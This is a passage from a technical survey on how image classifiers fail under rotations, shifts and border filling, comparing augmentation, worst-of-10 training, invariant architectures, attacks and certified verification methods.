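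A network could in principle learn to avoid the problem, because ordinary convolutional layers can act as blurring filters (*How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, 2021). But training does little to encourage this. When Zhang let training adjust his blur filters instead of fixing them, accuracy held steady but the CIFAR-10 network became less consistent under shifts. With the larger of the two filters he tried, consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%.

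Some older networks, such as VGG-16, end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position. Their predictions can therefore depend on where a feature appears, even without aliasing. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these layers in VGG-16 with global average pooling, the network became more stable, but a periodic sensitivity remained, which they attribute to the spacing of the downsampling grid.

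### Convolution has no built-in symmetry for rotation or scale

Even with perfect sampling, a convolutional network would not be equivariant to rotation. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour responds strongly to a vertical edge and not at all to a horizontal one. When a vertical edge shifts, the response moves with it, but when the edge turns through 90 degrees, the response disappears and the network needs a different filter to detect it. Global average pooling doesn't help, because it averages each filter's responses over positions, and the rotated edge activates a different filter. Scaling causes the same problem, since a filter that matches stripes four pixels wide is a worse match for stripes five pixels wide.

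How much a small rotation affects a layer depends on the size of the patterns the layer detects. A rotation of 10 degrees moves the ends of a line seven pixels long by only about half a pixel, so early layers with small filters are hardly affected. Later layers are affected more because they combine parts that lie far apart. The same rotation moves a wheel 80 pixels from the centre of the picture by 14 pixels.

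A convolutional network can still learn to recognise rotated objects by learning filters for several orientations. When Engstrom and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, without changing its design, its accuracy after one random rotation rose from 75.4% to 91.1%. Convolutional networks need rotated examples because rotational symmetry isn't built into them, and its absence does most harm when nearly all the training photographs are upright.

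Vision transformers have even less symmetry built in. They convert each patch of the picture, often 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers, and usually add a code for the patch's position. A shift by a whole patch keeps each patch's contents but changes its position code. A shift by one pixel changes the contents of every patch, and a rotation changes both the contents and the arrangement.

Even so, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* reports that trained transformers are often more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks, and that larger and more accurate models tend to be more equivariant whatever their design. Training evidently matters a great deal, as the steadiness of DINOv2 compared with an ordinary vision transformer also suggests. However, the Lie derivative describes how the output begins to change as a transformation starts from zero, so a good score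 doesn't guarantee correct answers at rotations of 20 or 30 degrees.

### Interpolation and filled borders add something unfamiliar

Rotating a picture in software also changes its texture. Each pixel in the rotated picture takes its value from a point in the original. If that point lies midway between four pixels, interpolation averages them equally, which can turn fine stripes grey. There is no blur where the point lies exactly on a pixel, so the amount of blur varies across the picture and with the angle. Classifiers can fail without this blur, because Shifman and Weiss's one-pixel shifts use no interpolation and still change labels. It's unclear how much blur contributes to failures under rotation, since Engstrom and colleagues didn't test it on its own.

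The table compares the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks with black and with mirrored border filling to measure the filling's effect. Two of the networks were trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, one with each kind of filling.

| Training | One random transformation, black | One random transformation, mirrored | Grid search, black | Grid search, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.8 | 66.4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
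| Transformed pictures, black filling | 91.1 | 87.7 | 59.9 | 40.6 |
| Transformed pictures, mirrored filling | 88.4 | 91.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 |

Filling with mirrored content instead of black recovers about 6 of the 32 points of accuracy that the standard network loses on a random transformation. It doesn't help under the grid search, but small differences there mean little, because accuracy on what appears to be the same test with black filling is 2.8% in the paper's main results and 8.1% in this comparison.

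For the networks trained on transformed pictures, filling the border in an unfamiliar way lowers accuracy by only about 3 points on a random transformation, but by 12 to 19 points under the grid search. The border rarely changes the prediction at a random setting, but the grid search tries hundreds of combinations and often finds one where it does.

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, compared five kinds of filling by simulating a camera turning sideways, which slides and stretches the picture. They counted the CIFAR-10 pictures they could prove would keep their correct label over a whole range of angles. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, they succeeded on 34% of pictures with black filling, 33% with grey, and 42% with either mirroring the picture or repeating its outermost pixels. For turns of up to 5 degrees, they succeeded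 on between 7% and 9% of pictures, whichever filling they used.

Durand and colleagues attribute the difference at 2.5 degrees to the stark borders, which make the pictures unlike the training data. A fifth filling, which wraps the opposite side of the picture round, supports the idea that abrupt edges matter more than the colour black. It supplies real image content but leaves a visible seam, and it reached only 35%. But the test used only 100 pictures, and a harsh edge also makes pixel values vary more as the camera turns, which makes a proof harder to find. The eight-point gain may therefore reflect easier proofs as well as a more stable network. Mirrored filling made no difference with the study's traffic-sign networks, for which no picture could be proved stable under turns of up to 5 degrees.

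### Which causes explain which failures?

Random transformations lower average accuracy mainly because the training set lacks rotated and shifted pictures. On randomly transformed pictures with black borders, the standard network scored 60.8%, and a network trained on such pictures scored 91.1%. A network trained on transformed pictures with mirrored borders scored 88.4%, although those pictures had no black borders. Training with mirrored borders therefore closed about nine tenths of the gap, which leaves only about 3 points for the difference in borders. The comparison can't separate the effect of orientation from that of blur, because both sets of transformed training pictures contained both.

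Failures at particular settings are harder to explain. Engstrom and colleagues marked every angle at which a network misclassified each of 50 random pictures from each collection. The failing angles were often scattered, so a network could be wrong at one angle, right a few degrees further on, and then wrong again. If unfamiliar orientation were the only problem, errors would probably become steadily more common as the angle grew.

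Training on transformed pictures reduced these failures much more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the retrained network classified 69.3% of randomly rotated pictures correctly, a higher share than for unaltered ones, so rotation no longer lowered its average accuracy. But a search over angles still reduced its accuracy to 47.3%, 22 points below the figure for one random rotation. The corresponding drop for the standard network was 23 points. On CIFAR-10, retraining shrank the drop from 51 points to 15, so the training data seem to account for most of these failures in small pictures as well.

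Aliasing is a plausible cause of much of the remainder. It makes the output depend on exactly how the picture lines up with the sampling grid, and that alignment changes irregularly as the picture turns. But interpolation blur also varies with the angle, and a picture that the network barely classifies correctly may switch to another label and back for many reasons. In Zhang's clips, blurring before downsampling reduced label changes under rotation by only a sixth, though this blurring leaves some aliasing behind. A stronger test would run a network without downsampling on pictures rotated in small steps and check whether the scattered failures disappear, as Azulay and Weiss did for shifts.

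## How far do augmentation, robust training and architecture help?

If a network fails on rotated pictures because it has seen hardly any, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. In random augmentation, the software applies a random rotation and shift to each picture every time it comes up in training, and keeps the original label. This adds little computation.

Engstrom and colleagues retrained their networks this way, using the same range as in their tests. On CIFAR-10, single-draw accuracy rose from 60.9% to 90.9%, about the same as the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST. On ImageNet it rose only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 10 points to 66.0%.

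The ImageNet result may understate what augmentation can do. When the search covered only shifts, the augmented network scored 45.7%, compared with 60.4% for the standard network and 45.2% for the network trained without random crops. The new transformations may therefore have replaced the usual crops instead of adding to them. On the larger black canvas, augmentation raised ImageNet accuracy under the joint search from 15.4% to 28.5%, a much bigger gain.

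Augmentation also works best when test images have the same border filling as the training images. Alternating between black and mirrored filling during training mostly solved this. The resulting CIFAR-10 network scored 57.0% and 52.6% under the two grid searches, within 3 points of the networks trained on each filling alone.

### Training on the worst of ten transformations

Random augmentation spends most of its effort on transformations that the network already handles. Ten draws are much more likely than one to include a setting that fools it, and worst-of-10 training makes use of this. For each training picture, it does the following:

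1. Draw ten combinations of angle and shift at random from the permitted range.
2. Apply each combination to the picture and compute the network's loss, a number that is high when the true label gets a low score.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss and discard the other nine.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on that version.

Ideally, training would minimise the average over all pictures of

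max over α in S of L(φ(x, α), y),

where L is the loss and S the permitted range. The highest of ten random losses is a rough estimate of this maximum, and never more than the true value. Searching the full grid at each step would multiply the training time by hundreds, and Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient often misses the worst setting. With ten draws, each step needs ten forward passes through the network and one backward pass, instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long.

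The same paper tests majority voting, which changes only how the trained network is used. The software classifies several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the picture's width, and returns the most common label. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the grid search, in per cent.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
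| Standard training | 99.3 / 26.0 | 92.6 / 2.8 | 76.0 / 31.4 |
| Random augmentation | 99.5 / 95.8 | 90.0 / 58.9 | 66.0 / 32.9 |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.5 / 97.3 | 91.3 / 69.2 | 76.1 / 52.8 |
| Worst-of-10 and voting | 99.4 / 97.0 | 93.4 / 77.3 | 74.9 / 56.5 |
| Worst-of-10 on a wider range, and voting | 99.4 / 98.5 | 93.4 / 81.5 | 73.4 / 56.2 |

The best combined results under attack are 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The same attack previously left 3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correct, and the improvement barely lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training beats random augmentation by 20 points under the search, but also by 10 points on unaltered pictures. Harder training examples alone would be unlikely to produce that second gap, so some of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the two training runs.

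Voting on its own is much less useful. It raised the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the search only from 2.8% to 7.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 80.4%. On MNIST, it made the standard network worse under attack (18.8% instead of 26.0%). Most of the votes come from rotated copies, and a network that handles rotation badly casts bad votes. If the attack has already turned the picture by 30 degrees, some copies end up turned by 45. This probably explains why voting works better on CIFAR-10 after training on the wider range, which allows rotations of up to 40 degrees. (With many more samples and a suitable choice of random changes, a vote can also carry a proof, as in randomised smoothing.)

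A more elaborate kind of training has so far added little on ordinary convolutional networks. Jiao and colleagues first search for the regions of a picture that most support the network's prediction. They then transform the picture and train the network to rely on the corresponding regions. On ImageNet, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points on rotated pictures and 0.9 on scaled ones. ConvNeXt-B gained 0.8 points on scaled pictures but lost 0.2 on rotated ones. Accuracy on untransformed pictures fell by 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.3 for ConvNeXt-B. Jiao and colleagues compared these results with the original networks, not with networks given the same amount of extra training on transformed pictures, so ordinary augmentation may explain part of the gains.

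### Does training against pixel noise help with rotation?

Adversarial training, the best-known robust training method, targets pixel noise. At each step, it uses the network's gradients to find the most harmful noise within an ℓ∞ limit, then trains the network on the noisy image. One might hope that this would also make the network more robust to other changes.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Engstrom and colleagues was less robust to combined rotations and shifts than the standard network, scoring 1.2% under the joint grid search compared with 26.0%. Nearly all of the difference came from shifts. Under the search over shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the standard network, while under rotation alone the two scored about the same (72.0% and 71.0%).

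The CIFAR-10 network was slightly more accurate than the standard one under the joint search (6.0% against 2.8%), but less accurate under rotations alone (21.0% against 24.7%) and shifts alone (59.0% against 66.2%). Its clean accuracy was only 80.2%. When an attack combined pixel noise with rotations and shifts, the drop in accuracy was roughly the sum of the drops from each, so a network that has to withstand both needs a defence against both. The experiment did not include an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

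### AugMix and the limits of average accuracy

AugMix is a form of augmentation meant to help with alterations the network has never seen. It trains the network on blends of several randomly altered versions of each picture, and penalises it for giving different outputs on different blends. Li and colleagues tested AugMix at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C, its average accuracy was 65.6%, compared with 53.9% for the undefended network. On ImageNet-C, it averaged 25.7%, compared with 18.3% for the undefended network and 21.9% for the certified classifier.

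Li and colleagues tried to prove that the predictions of classifiers trained with AugMix hold under any combination of blur, shift, brightness and contrast changes within fixed limits. For CIFAR-10, the limits were a slight blur, shifts of up to 5 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 10%. The proof succeeded for 0.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and none of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 58.2% of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 32.8% of the ImageNet pictures for Li and colleagues' own classifiers.

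An attack would not necessarily fool AugMix on the other 99.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures. AugMix was not trained for certification, and the method of proof needs a network that stays accurate on heavily randomised copies of its input. The undefended CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 0.0% for the same combination, yet it correctly classified 9.6% of pictures under all 100 random draws. AugMix's average and certified scores don't show whether its true worst-case accuracy is very poor, quite good or somewhere in between.

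### Networks with invariance built in

Some network designs can remove certain failures without relying on training, by making the output exactly invariant. The mildest design change, the blur that Zhang added before downsampling, only reduces sensitivity to shifts.

One of them, adaptive polyphase sampling (APS), changes which pixels downsampling keeps. In the earlier example, the striped row became 0, 0 or 1, 1 depending on the shift. APS compares the two possible selections and keeps the one with the larger values, so the result is 1, 1 either way. A picture has four possible selections, because rows and columns can each start at the first or second position. If the network ends with global average pooling, a whole-pixel shift can no longer change the label.

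AFC, the network that kept its output under wrap-around shifts in the comparison above, is also invariant to shifts by a fraction of a pixel, provided that ideal interpolation produces the shifted picture. It filters out fine detail before downsampling and replaces the usual nonlinear steps with polynomials. Squaring a pattern at most doubles its highest frequency, so the network can sample finely enough to represent the new detail and then filter it out.

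Both guarantees hold only if content that leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. A real camera movement brings in new content instead, so AFC still changed some of its predicted labels in that comparison.

Exact rotation invariance is possible for quarter turns. At 90 degrees, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so in a square picture with its centre at (width − 1)/2, the source of the output pixel (i, j) is (j, width − 1 − i). Every pixel lands exactly on a pixel position, with no interpolation and no empty corners. If a classifier averages its scores over the picture turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, turning the input by 90 degrees only changes the order of the four copies, and the average stays the same.

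Rotation-equivariant networks apply each filter in several orientations. Rotating the image by a quarter turn then moves the response from one copy of the filter to another, and pooling over all the copies removes the difference. Downsampling can still make the output depend on rotation. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, keeping only rows and columns 0, 2, 4 and so on selects different pixels after a quarter turn, because a clockwise turn moves row 0 to column 31, row 2 to column 29 and so on. Averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels avoids this problem. Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) also note in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* that strictly invariant designs need extra computation and memory.

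Equivariance to quarter turns does little to prevent the failures discussed so far, because the rotations involved are at most 30 degrees either way. Rotating filters by intermediate angles requires interpolation, so networks that use such filters are only approximately equivariant at those angles. Scaling has a similar problem, because no ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, other than 1, matches the pixels of the original and scaled images one to one. Invariance to quarter turns can also be harmful, because it implies invariance to half turns, which prevents the network from reliably telling a 6 from a 9.

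An experiment from April 2026 shows how specific such changes are. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues put global average pooling into VGG-16, as described above. This cut the number of trainable weights from 5.2 million to 82,000 and the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.06. A variant that also pooled features from earlier stages lowered the loss to 0.05.

They then rotated the pictures by up to 20 degrees and scaled them by factors from 0.1 to 2. The pooled networks did no better than the original, because each filter still responds to a particular orientation and size. The original was among the most accurate under rotation, with over 62% accuracy at 20 degrees, and was slightly better on shrunken pictures. The variant that handled shifts best was the least accurate under rotation, though it started lower and declined at about the same rate. The paper concludes that building in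 invariance to shifts is better than augmentation alone, but its experiments compare the new designs only with the original network.

### Straightening or cropping the picture first

Another approach, canonicalisation, leaves the classifier unchanged and converts every rotated or scaled version of a picture to one standard version, such as the upright one, before classification. If the conversion always produces exactly the same picture, the label can't change.

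Turning a picture until its brightest quarter is at the top left makes all four quarter-turned versions identical, unless two quarters tie for brightest. This doesn't work reliably for other angles. Interpolation leaves small differences between the straightened pictures, and a turn of a few degrees can change which quarter is brightest, making the result jump by 90 degrees.

Spatial transformers instead learn how to correct the picture before it is classified. A small network estimates how the picture has been rotated, scaled or otherwise moved, the software undoes the estimated change, and the classifier labels the result. Schmidt and colleagues estimate each kind of change separately and limit its range, because unrestricted versions can learn useless corrections, such as squashing the picture into a line. The method does not guarantee invariance, because the estimate can be wrong.

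Straightening images with a learned correction before classifying them can work very well on average. On rotated handwritten digits, this raised an unchanged classifier's accuracy from 53.0% to 96.1%, though accuracy on upright digits fell by about 2 points. The correction also caused new errors. The classifier had originally labelled 4,297 rotated 2s correctly, but it got 372 of them wrong after straightening.

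The advantage is much smaller over a network already trained on transformed pictures. Schmidt and colleagues tested their method on two collections of moth photographs with random rotation, scaling and shearing. Accuracy on the two collections was 90.2% and 61.7% with ordinary training, 95.1% and 70.7% with augmentation, and 96.5% and 72.8% with the better version of their method for each. Augmentation alone gave about four fifths of the total gain over ordinary training.

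Straightening can also remove useful information. On breast ultrasound images with no added transformations, it lowered accuracy from 92.3% to between 82% and 85%. One side of an ultrasound image always faces the source of the signal, so the image's orientation is informative. Schmidt and colleagues also attribute the drop to the small training set of 546 images.

Shifman and Weiss use a simpler form of standardisation for shifts, which they call Robust Inference by Crop Selection. It scores every window of a fixed size within the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the classifier. That window must also score higher than its eight immediate neighbours. If the picture shifts by a pixel, the same window usually remains inside it and keeps the highest score, so the classifier receives the same pixels.

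The score must depend only on the pixels inside the window, but it doesn't need to identify the object. One version multiplies each window by a fixed pattern of random numbers. Another uses a filter that responds to large bright or dark regions.

The method comes with a bound. Suppose that the picture is n pixels wide, the window k pixels wide, and the largest shift Δ pixels in any direction. Each picture has n − k + 1 window positions along each axis. All the shifted versions together cover n − k + 1 + 2Δ positions, and they have n − k + 1 − 2Δ in common. If the best window is among the common ones, every version selects it. If the best window is equally likely to be anywhere, the share of pictures whose answer cannot change is therefore at least

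((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))².

For a picture of 224 pixels and a window of 140, the bound is (83/87)², or 91%, for one-pixel shifts and 42% for shifts of up to nine pixels. A smaller window improves the bound but gives the classifier less of the picture.

In tests, the networks did much better than the bound, because a classifier often gives two different windows the same label. With the region filter, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 1.2% of pictures, compared with 6.6% without it. For shifts of up to nine pixels, the figure fell from 15.8% to 10.6%. DINOv2's accuracy dropped from 84.1% to 82.4%, but the small ConvNeXt lost over 5 points, so the loss in accuracy depends a good deal on the network.

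Shifman and Weiss make the same method exactly invariant to shifts that wrap round by letting the windows wrap round too. Every shifted version of the picture then contains the same set of windows, so the highest-scoring one is always the same. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% with this change and needed no retraining.

The bound for realistic shifts is weaker than this. It gives the share of pictures whose classification stays the same, but not which ones, and it assumes the best window is equally likely to be anywhere. It also covers only whole-pixel shifts. Shifman and Weiss expect that enlarging the picture before choosing a window would extend the method to fractions of a pixel, but they have not tested this.

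## Why is surviving an attack weaker than a guarantee?

Worst-of-10 training raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under rotations and shifts from 3% to 69%. Both figures come from searching a grid of 775 combinations, and a different search of the same networks would give different figures. One wrong label proves that a network fails on a picture, but proving that it never fails requires ruling out errors at every setting in the range. When the range is continuous, testing a finite number of settings can't do that.

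### The same networks under three attacks

Engstrom and colleagues attacked their networks with the grid, the worst of ten random draws, and a gradient search, all over the same range of rotations and shifts. Gradient search is the usual way to find adversarial pixel noise. Here it starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 small steps. At each step, it computes how a slight change in the angle or shift would affect the loss, then adjusts both in the direction that raises it. The table gives the percentage of pictures still classified correctly.

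| Network | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, trained against pixel noise | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel noise | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, random augmentation | 66.0 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

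Testing the standard CIFAR-10 network with only the gradient search would suggest that it keeps two thirds of its correct answers. But ten random tries leave about a fifth of them, and the grid search leaves almost none. On the augmented ImageNet network, the gradient search doesn't measurably reduce accuracy, while the grid search halves it.

The choice of attack can also reverse a comparison between networks. On CIFAR-10, the standard network looks almost twice as robust as the one trained against pixel noise under the gradient search, but less robust under the grid search. On MNIST, the network trained against pixel noise looks slightly more robust than the standard one under the gradient search, but much less robust under the grid search. A weak attack overstates the robustness of some networks much more than others, so it is unreliable even for judging which of two networks is more robust.

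A similar reversal affects one result in which an undefended network beat a certified one. When Li and colleagues rotated ImageNet pictures at random, the undefended network led their certified network by 40.0% to 37.8%. They then tried two stronger attacks that adapt to the network, and reported the lower result. The undefended network fell to 37.0% and theirs stayed at 37.8%. On 500 test pictures, a lead of 11 had become a deficit of four, which is effectively a tie. Under scaling, the undefended network kept a clear lead, 49.8% to 36.4%.

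### Why following the gradient fails

Gradient search works well for finding harmful pixel noise because the loss has many peaks of similar height. Whichever peak the search reaches, the noise it finds is nearly as harmful as the worst possible noise.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for sample pictures as the rotation angle and sideways shift varied, and found many peaks, often low ones. A gradient-based attack climbs a nearby peak and stops. If the network still classifies the picture correctly at that peak, the attack has failed on that picture, even if a much higher peak lies a few degrees away. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the attack almost no direction to follow.

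They suspect that the low peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few settings to adjust. This is plausible. An attack on the pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture can change 3,072 numbers, so when changing one of them no longer helps, changing another probably will. A rotation and shift has only three numbers, so the search quickly runs out of other directions to try. But three numbers are few enough to search with a grid, whereas trying every combination of just ten values for each of 3,072 numbers would take 10³⁰⁷² pictures.

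Because the failing angles are scattered too, a network that is right at 10 degrees and at 14 may still be wrong at 12.

### What a search can miss

Suppose that a network classifies a picture correctly at every angle within 30 degrees either way, except between 12.1 and 12.6 degrees. The failing interval is half a degree wide and the whole range is 60 degrees wide, so one random draw finds the error with probability 0.5/60, or 1/120. The probability that k independent draws find it is

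1 − (119/120)ᵏ.

The chance of finding the error is about 8% with ten random draws, 57% with a hundred, and 99% with about 550. A grid that tests every even number of degrees tries 12 and 14 but misses the error between them, however often someone repeats the test.

Suppose every picture in a test set has one such interval, each in a different place. The true worst-case accuracy is zero, since every picture fails at some angle. Accuracy at a single random angle is over 99%, and an attack that tries 100 random angles would report about 43%. All three figures are correct, but only the first measures accuracy against an adversary who can choose the angle.

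The grid of Engstrom and colleagues leaves the same gaps between angles as the grid in the example, because its 31 equally spaced angles over 60 degrees are 2 degrees apart. Its shifts are coarser still, with five positions 12 pixels apart along each axis on ImageNet. The grid tries 25 of the 49 × 49 = 2,401 whole-pixel shifts of up to 24 pixels along each axis. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift can change the predicted label, so the other 2,376 shifts probably cause errors on some pictures that passed. The grid results are therefore upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, just like the results of the weaker attacks. A finer grid gives a tighter bound, but it proves robustness only if there is also a limit on how much the network's scores can change between neighbouring grid points.

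If a network classifies a picture correctly at all of 100 randomly drawn angles, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3% of the range. That may be enough for an engineer if the angles arise by chance, but in a 60-degree range the failures could still cover almost 2 degrees, which an adversary could target.

### Defences that fell to later attacks

Many defences against pixel noise survived the attacks their designers tried, then fell to new ones. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors it would have led to. The three researchers bypassed all seven by adapting their attacks to each defence. Tramèr and colleagues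 later broke thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

A more recent example is "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed in 2024 that combines a network's internal results for noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 62% under adversarial noise of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced that to 11% by using standard methods to adapt the attack to the defence.

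A case from March 2026 shows that a standard test can miss errors. AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks, had become the usual measure of robustness to pixel noise. One recent defence gives each real label a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training steers noisy pictures of a cat towards "dummy cat", and the final step converts "dummy cat" back into "cat". AutoAttack searches for noise that pushes the "cat" score below any other score. The easiest way to do this is to raise "dummy cat", which still counts as a correct answer. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) attacked both scores at once, and the measured accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%. Their paper describes AutoAttack as having "certified" the higher figure, but an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the true figure could be lower still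 than 29.52%.

Changing one setting of an attack can make a large difference to the measured accuracy. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes a defence for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and tests it with an attack designed to cause errors without triggering the defence's detector. A weight β sets how strongly the attack is optimised to avoid detection. The defended network's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6% with β at 0 and 27.2% with β at 0.1. It rose to 34.7% with β at 1, because avoiding detection then had too much weight in the attack. The lowest of these accuracies is the most informative, and an untested value of β might give a lower one.

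An attack can fail even when the network is not robust, and one test can reveal this. If the permitted noise covers the full range from black to white, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) ran this test on small networks, and one widely used gradient attack still left an accuracy of 16%. The attack had failed to find errors that had to exist for the pictures still classified correctly.

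Reports of errors also need checking. The first version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues contained a bug that made the noise ten times larger than the defence allowed, and they had to correct their results. Anyone with the altered picture can check a reported error by measuring the noise and running the network once. But no fixed number of runs is enough to check a claim that no error exists anywhere in a continuous range.

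This history is a weaker argument against untested claims about rotation than against those about pixel noise. Many of the broken defences worked by making the gradient less useful to attackers, and a random or grid search over angles doesn't use the gradient. For rotations within 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, the adaptive attacks of Li and colleagues lowered the undefended network's accuracy only from 21.6% to 21.4%. When contrast and brightness could both change, the attacks lowered it from 21.0% to 9.6%, because random draws cover combinations less well. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training, an unproved defence, has held up under adapted attacks.

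### An error, a proof, or neither

An attack and a method of proof, applied to the same classifier and picture, can leave us in one of three positions:

- The attack found a setting at which the classifier is wrong.
- The proof succeeded, so the classifier is right at every setting in the range.
- The attack found no error and the proof did not succeed, so we don't know.

Li and colleagues tested a classifier on 500 rotated ImageNet pictures. It was wrong on 311 of them at one or more of the angles the attack tried. They proved it right at every angle in the range for 152 pictures, a certified accuracy of 30.4%. The other 37 pictures, or 7.4%, survived the attack but had no such proof.

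The attack may have missed an angle that fools the classifier on each of the 37 pictures, in which case the true worst-case accuracy is 30.4%. Or the classifier may be right on all 37 at every angle, with a proof too loose to show it, in which case the true figure is 37.8%. The true figure could also lie between the two. Two classifiers with the same certified accuracy and the same accuracy under attack could therefore differ by 7 points in true worst-case accuracy.

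Proofs can be loose for reasons unrelated to the network's errors. To certify shifts of up to 100 pixels on ImageNet, Li and colleagues let a network vote on many randomly shifted copies of each picture. When the random shifts had a standard deviation of 30 pixels, they could certify 50.0% of the pictures. At 20 pixels they could certify none, although that version labelled 70.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Under their formula, even if all 100,000 votes on a picture agreed, a standard deviation of 20 pixels would prove stability only for shifts of up to about 76 pixels, so even a perfect network would have had a certified accuracy of zero.

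Low certified accuracy is not evidence that a classifier is fragile, because a tighter proof might certify more pictures. High accuracy under attack is not proof of robustness either, since a better search might find errors that the attack missed. On MNIST, the gaps between the two accuracies are small, around 2 points. Li and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that their proofs are tight, because a small gap leaves little room for missed errors or failed proofs. The gaps on ImageNet are mostly much larger. For shifts of up to 100 pixels, the classifier kept 69.2% of pictures correct under attack, but almost a fifth of all pictures were undecided, meaning that they survived the attack but could not be certified.

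### When trying everything is a proof

If the number of possible transformations is finite, a search that tries them all shows whether the network is robust to them on a given picture. Whole-pixel shifts are the clearest case. The network is proven robust to the permitted shifts of a picture if it classifies every shifted copy correctly, and a single misclassified copy shows that it is not.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a program called VeriVis on this idea. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it also works on commercial image recognition services. Shifts of up to 10 pixels along each axis give 400 versions of each picture by the paper's count (441 if both ends of the range and the unshifted positions are included), and checking them took less than 9 seconds per picture on VGG-19, a large convolutional network.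 The number of brightness changes is also finite if brightness changes in whole steps of the 255 levels, and a picture has only three reflections (left to right, top to bottom, and both). On 100,000 ImageNet pictures, a small network called MobileNet kept its label under all three reflections for 32.8%. Those labels could still be wrong, since VeriVis compares the network's answers only with its answer for the unaltered picture.

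VeriVis finds every failing setting, so it can show how many a gradient search misses. For brightness changes, it found up to 64.8 times as many failing settings as the gradient search. The search probably wrongly passes far fewer pictures than that ratio suggests, because it needs to find only one failing setting to count a picture as lost.

Rotation is harder to check because an angle can take any value. Pei and colleagues make the number of distinct rotated pictures finite by rounding each rotated position to the nearest pixel instead of interpolating. The picture then changes only when some pixel's position crosses the midpoint between two grid points. Their tool, VeriVis, computes all the angles at which this happens and tests one rotated picture from each interval between them. For a picture 224 pixels wide and rotations of up to 2 degrees either way, there are at most 95,496 such angles,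 and the checks took about 12 minutes per picture on VGG-19. A range of 30 degrees either way would need roughly 15 times as many checks, or about three hours per picture.

The proof covers only rotations that use this rounding. With bilinear interpolation, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so the picture no longer stays the same over wide ranges of angles. A network that passes every rounded rotation could still fail on an interpolated one. Li and colleagues therefore treat VeriVis as a method for discrete transformations only, and they compare it with their own method on shifts but not on rotation or scaling.

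Combining transformations multiplies the number of checks. Covering rotations of up to 2 degrees together with shifts of up to 10 pixels would mean checking about 38 million versions of each picture, which would take more than three days at the same speed. For wide ranges, interpolated rotations and most combinations, a proof therefore has to cover a whole interval of settings at once.

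## How can a proof cover every angle by bounding pixel values?

A program can cover infinitely many angles by calculating with ranges of values instead of single values. For example, for all angles between 4 and 5 degrees, it calculates how dark and how bright each pixel can become, then bounds the scores the network could give to any picture within those limits. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, no angle in the interval can change the classification. This proof is deterministic, whereas guarantees based on random sampling hold only with a stated probability.

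The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the range into small intervals. Rotations within 30 degrees either way give 60 intervals of one degree.
2. For each interval, find a lower and an upper bound on every pixel that hold at every angle in the interval.
3. Carry the bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get the lowest and highest possible score for each label.
4. Check that the lowest score of the correct label is above the highest score of every other label.

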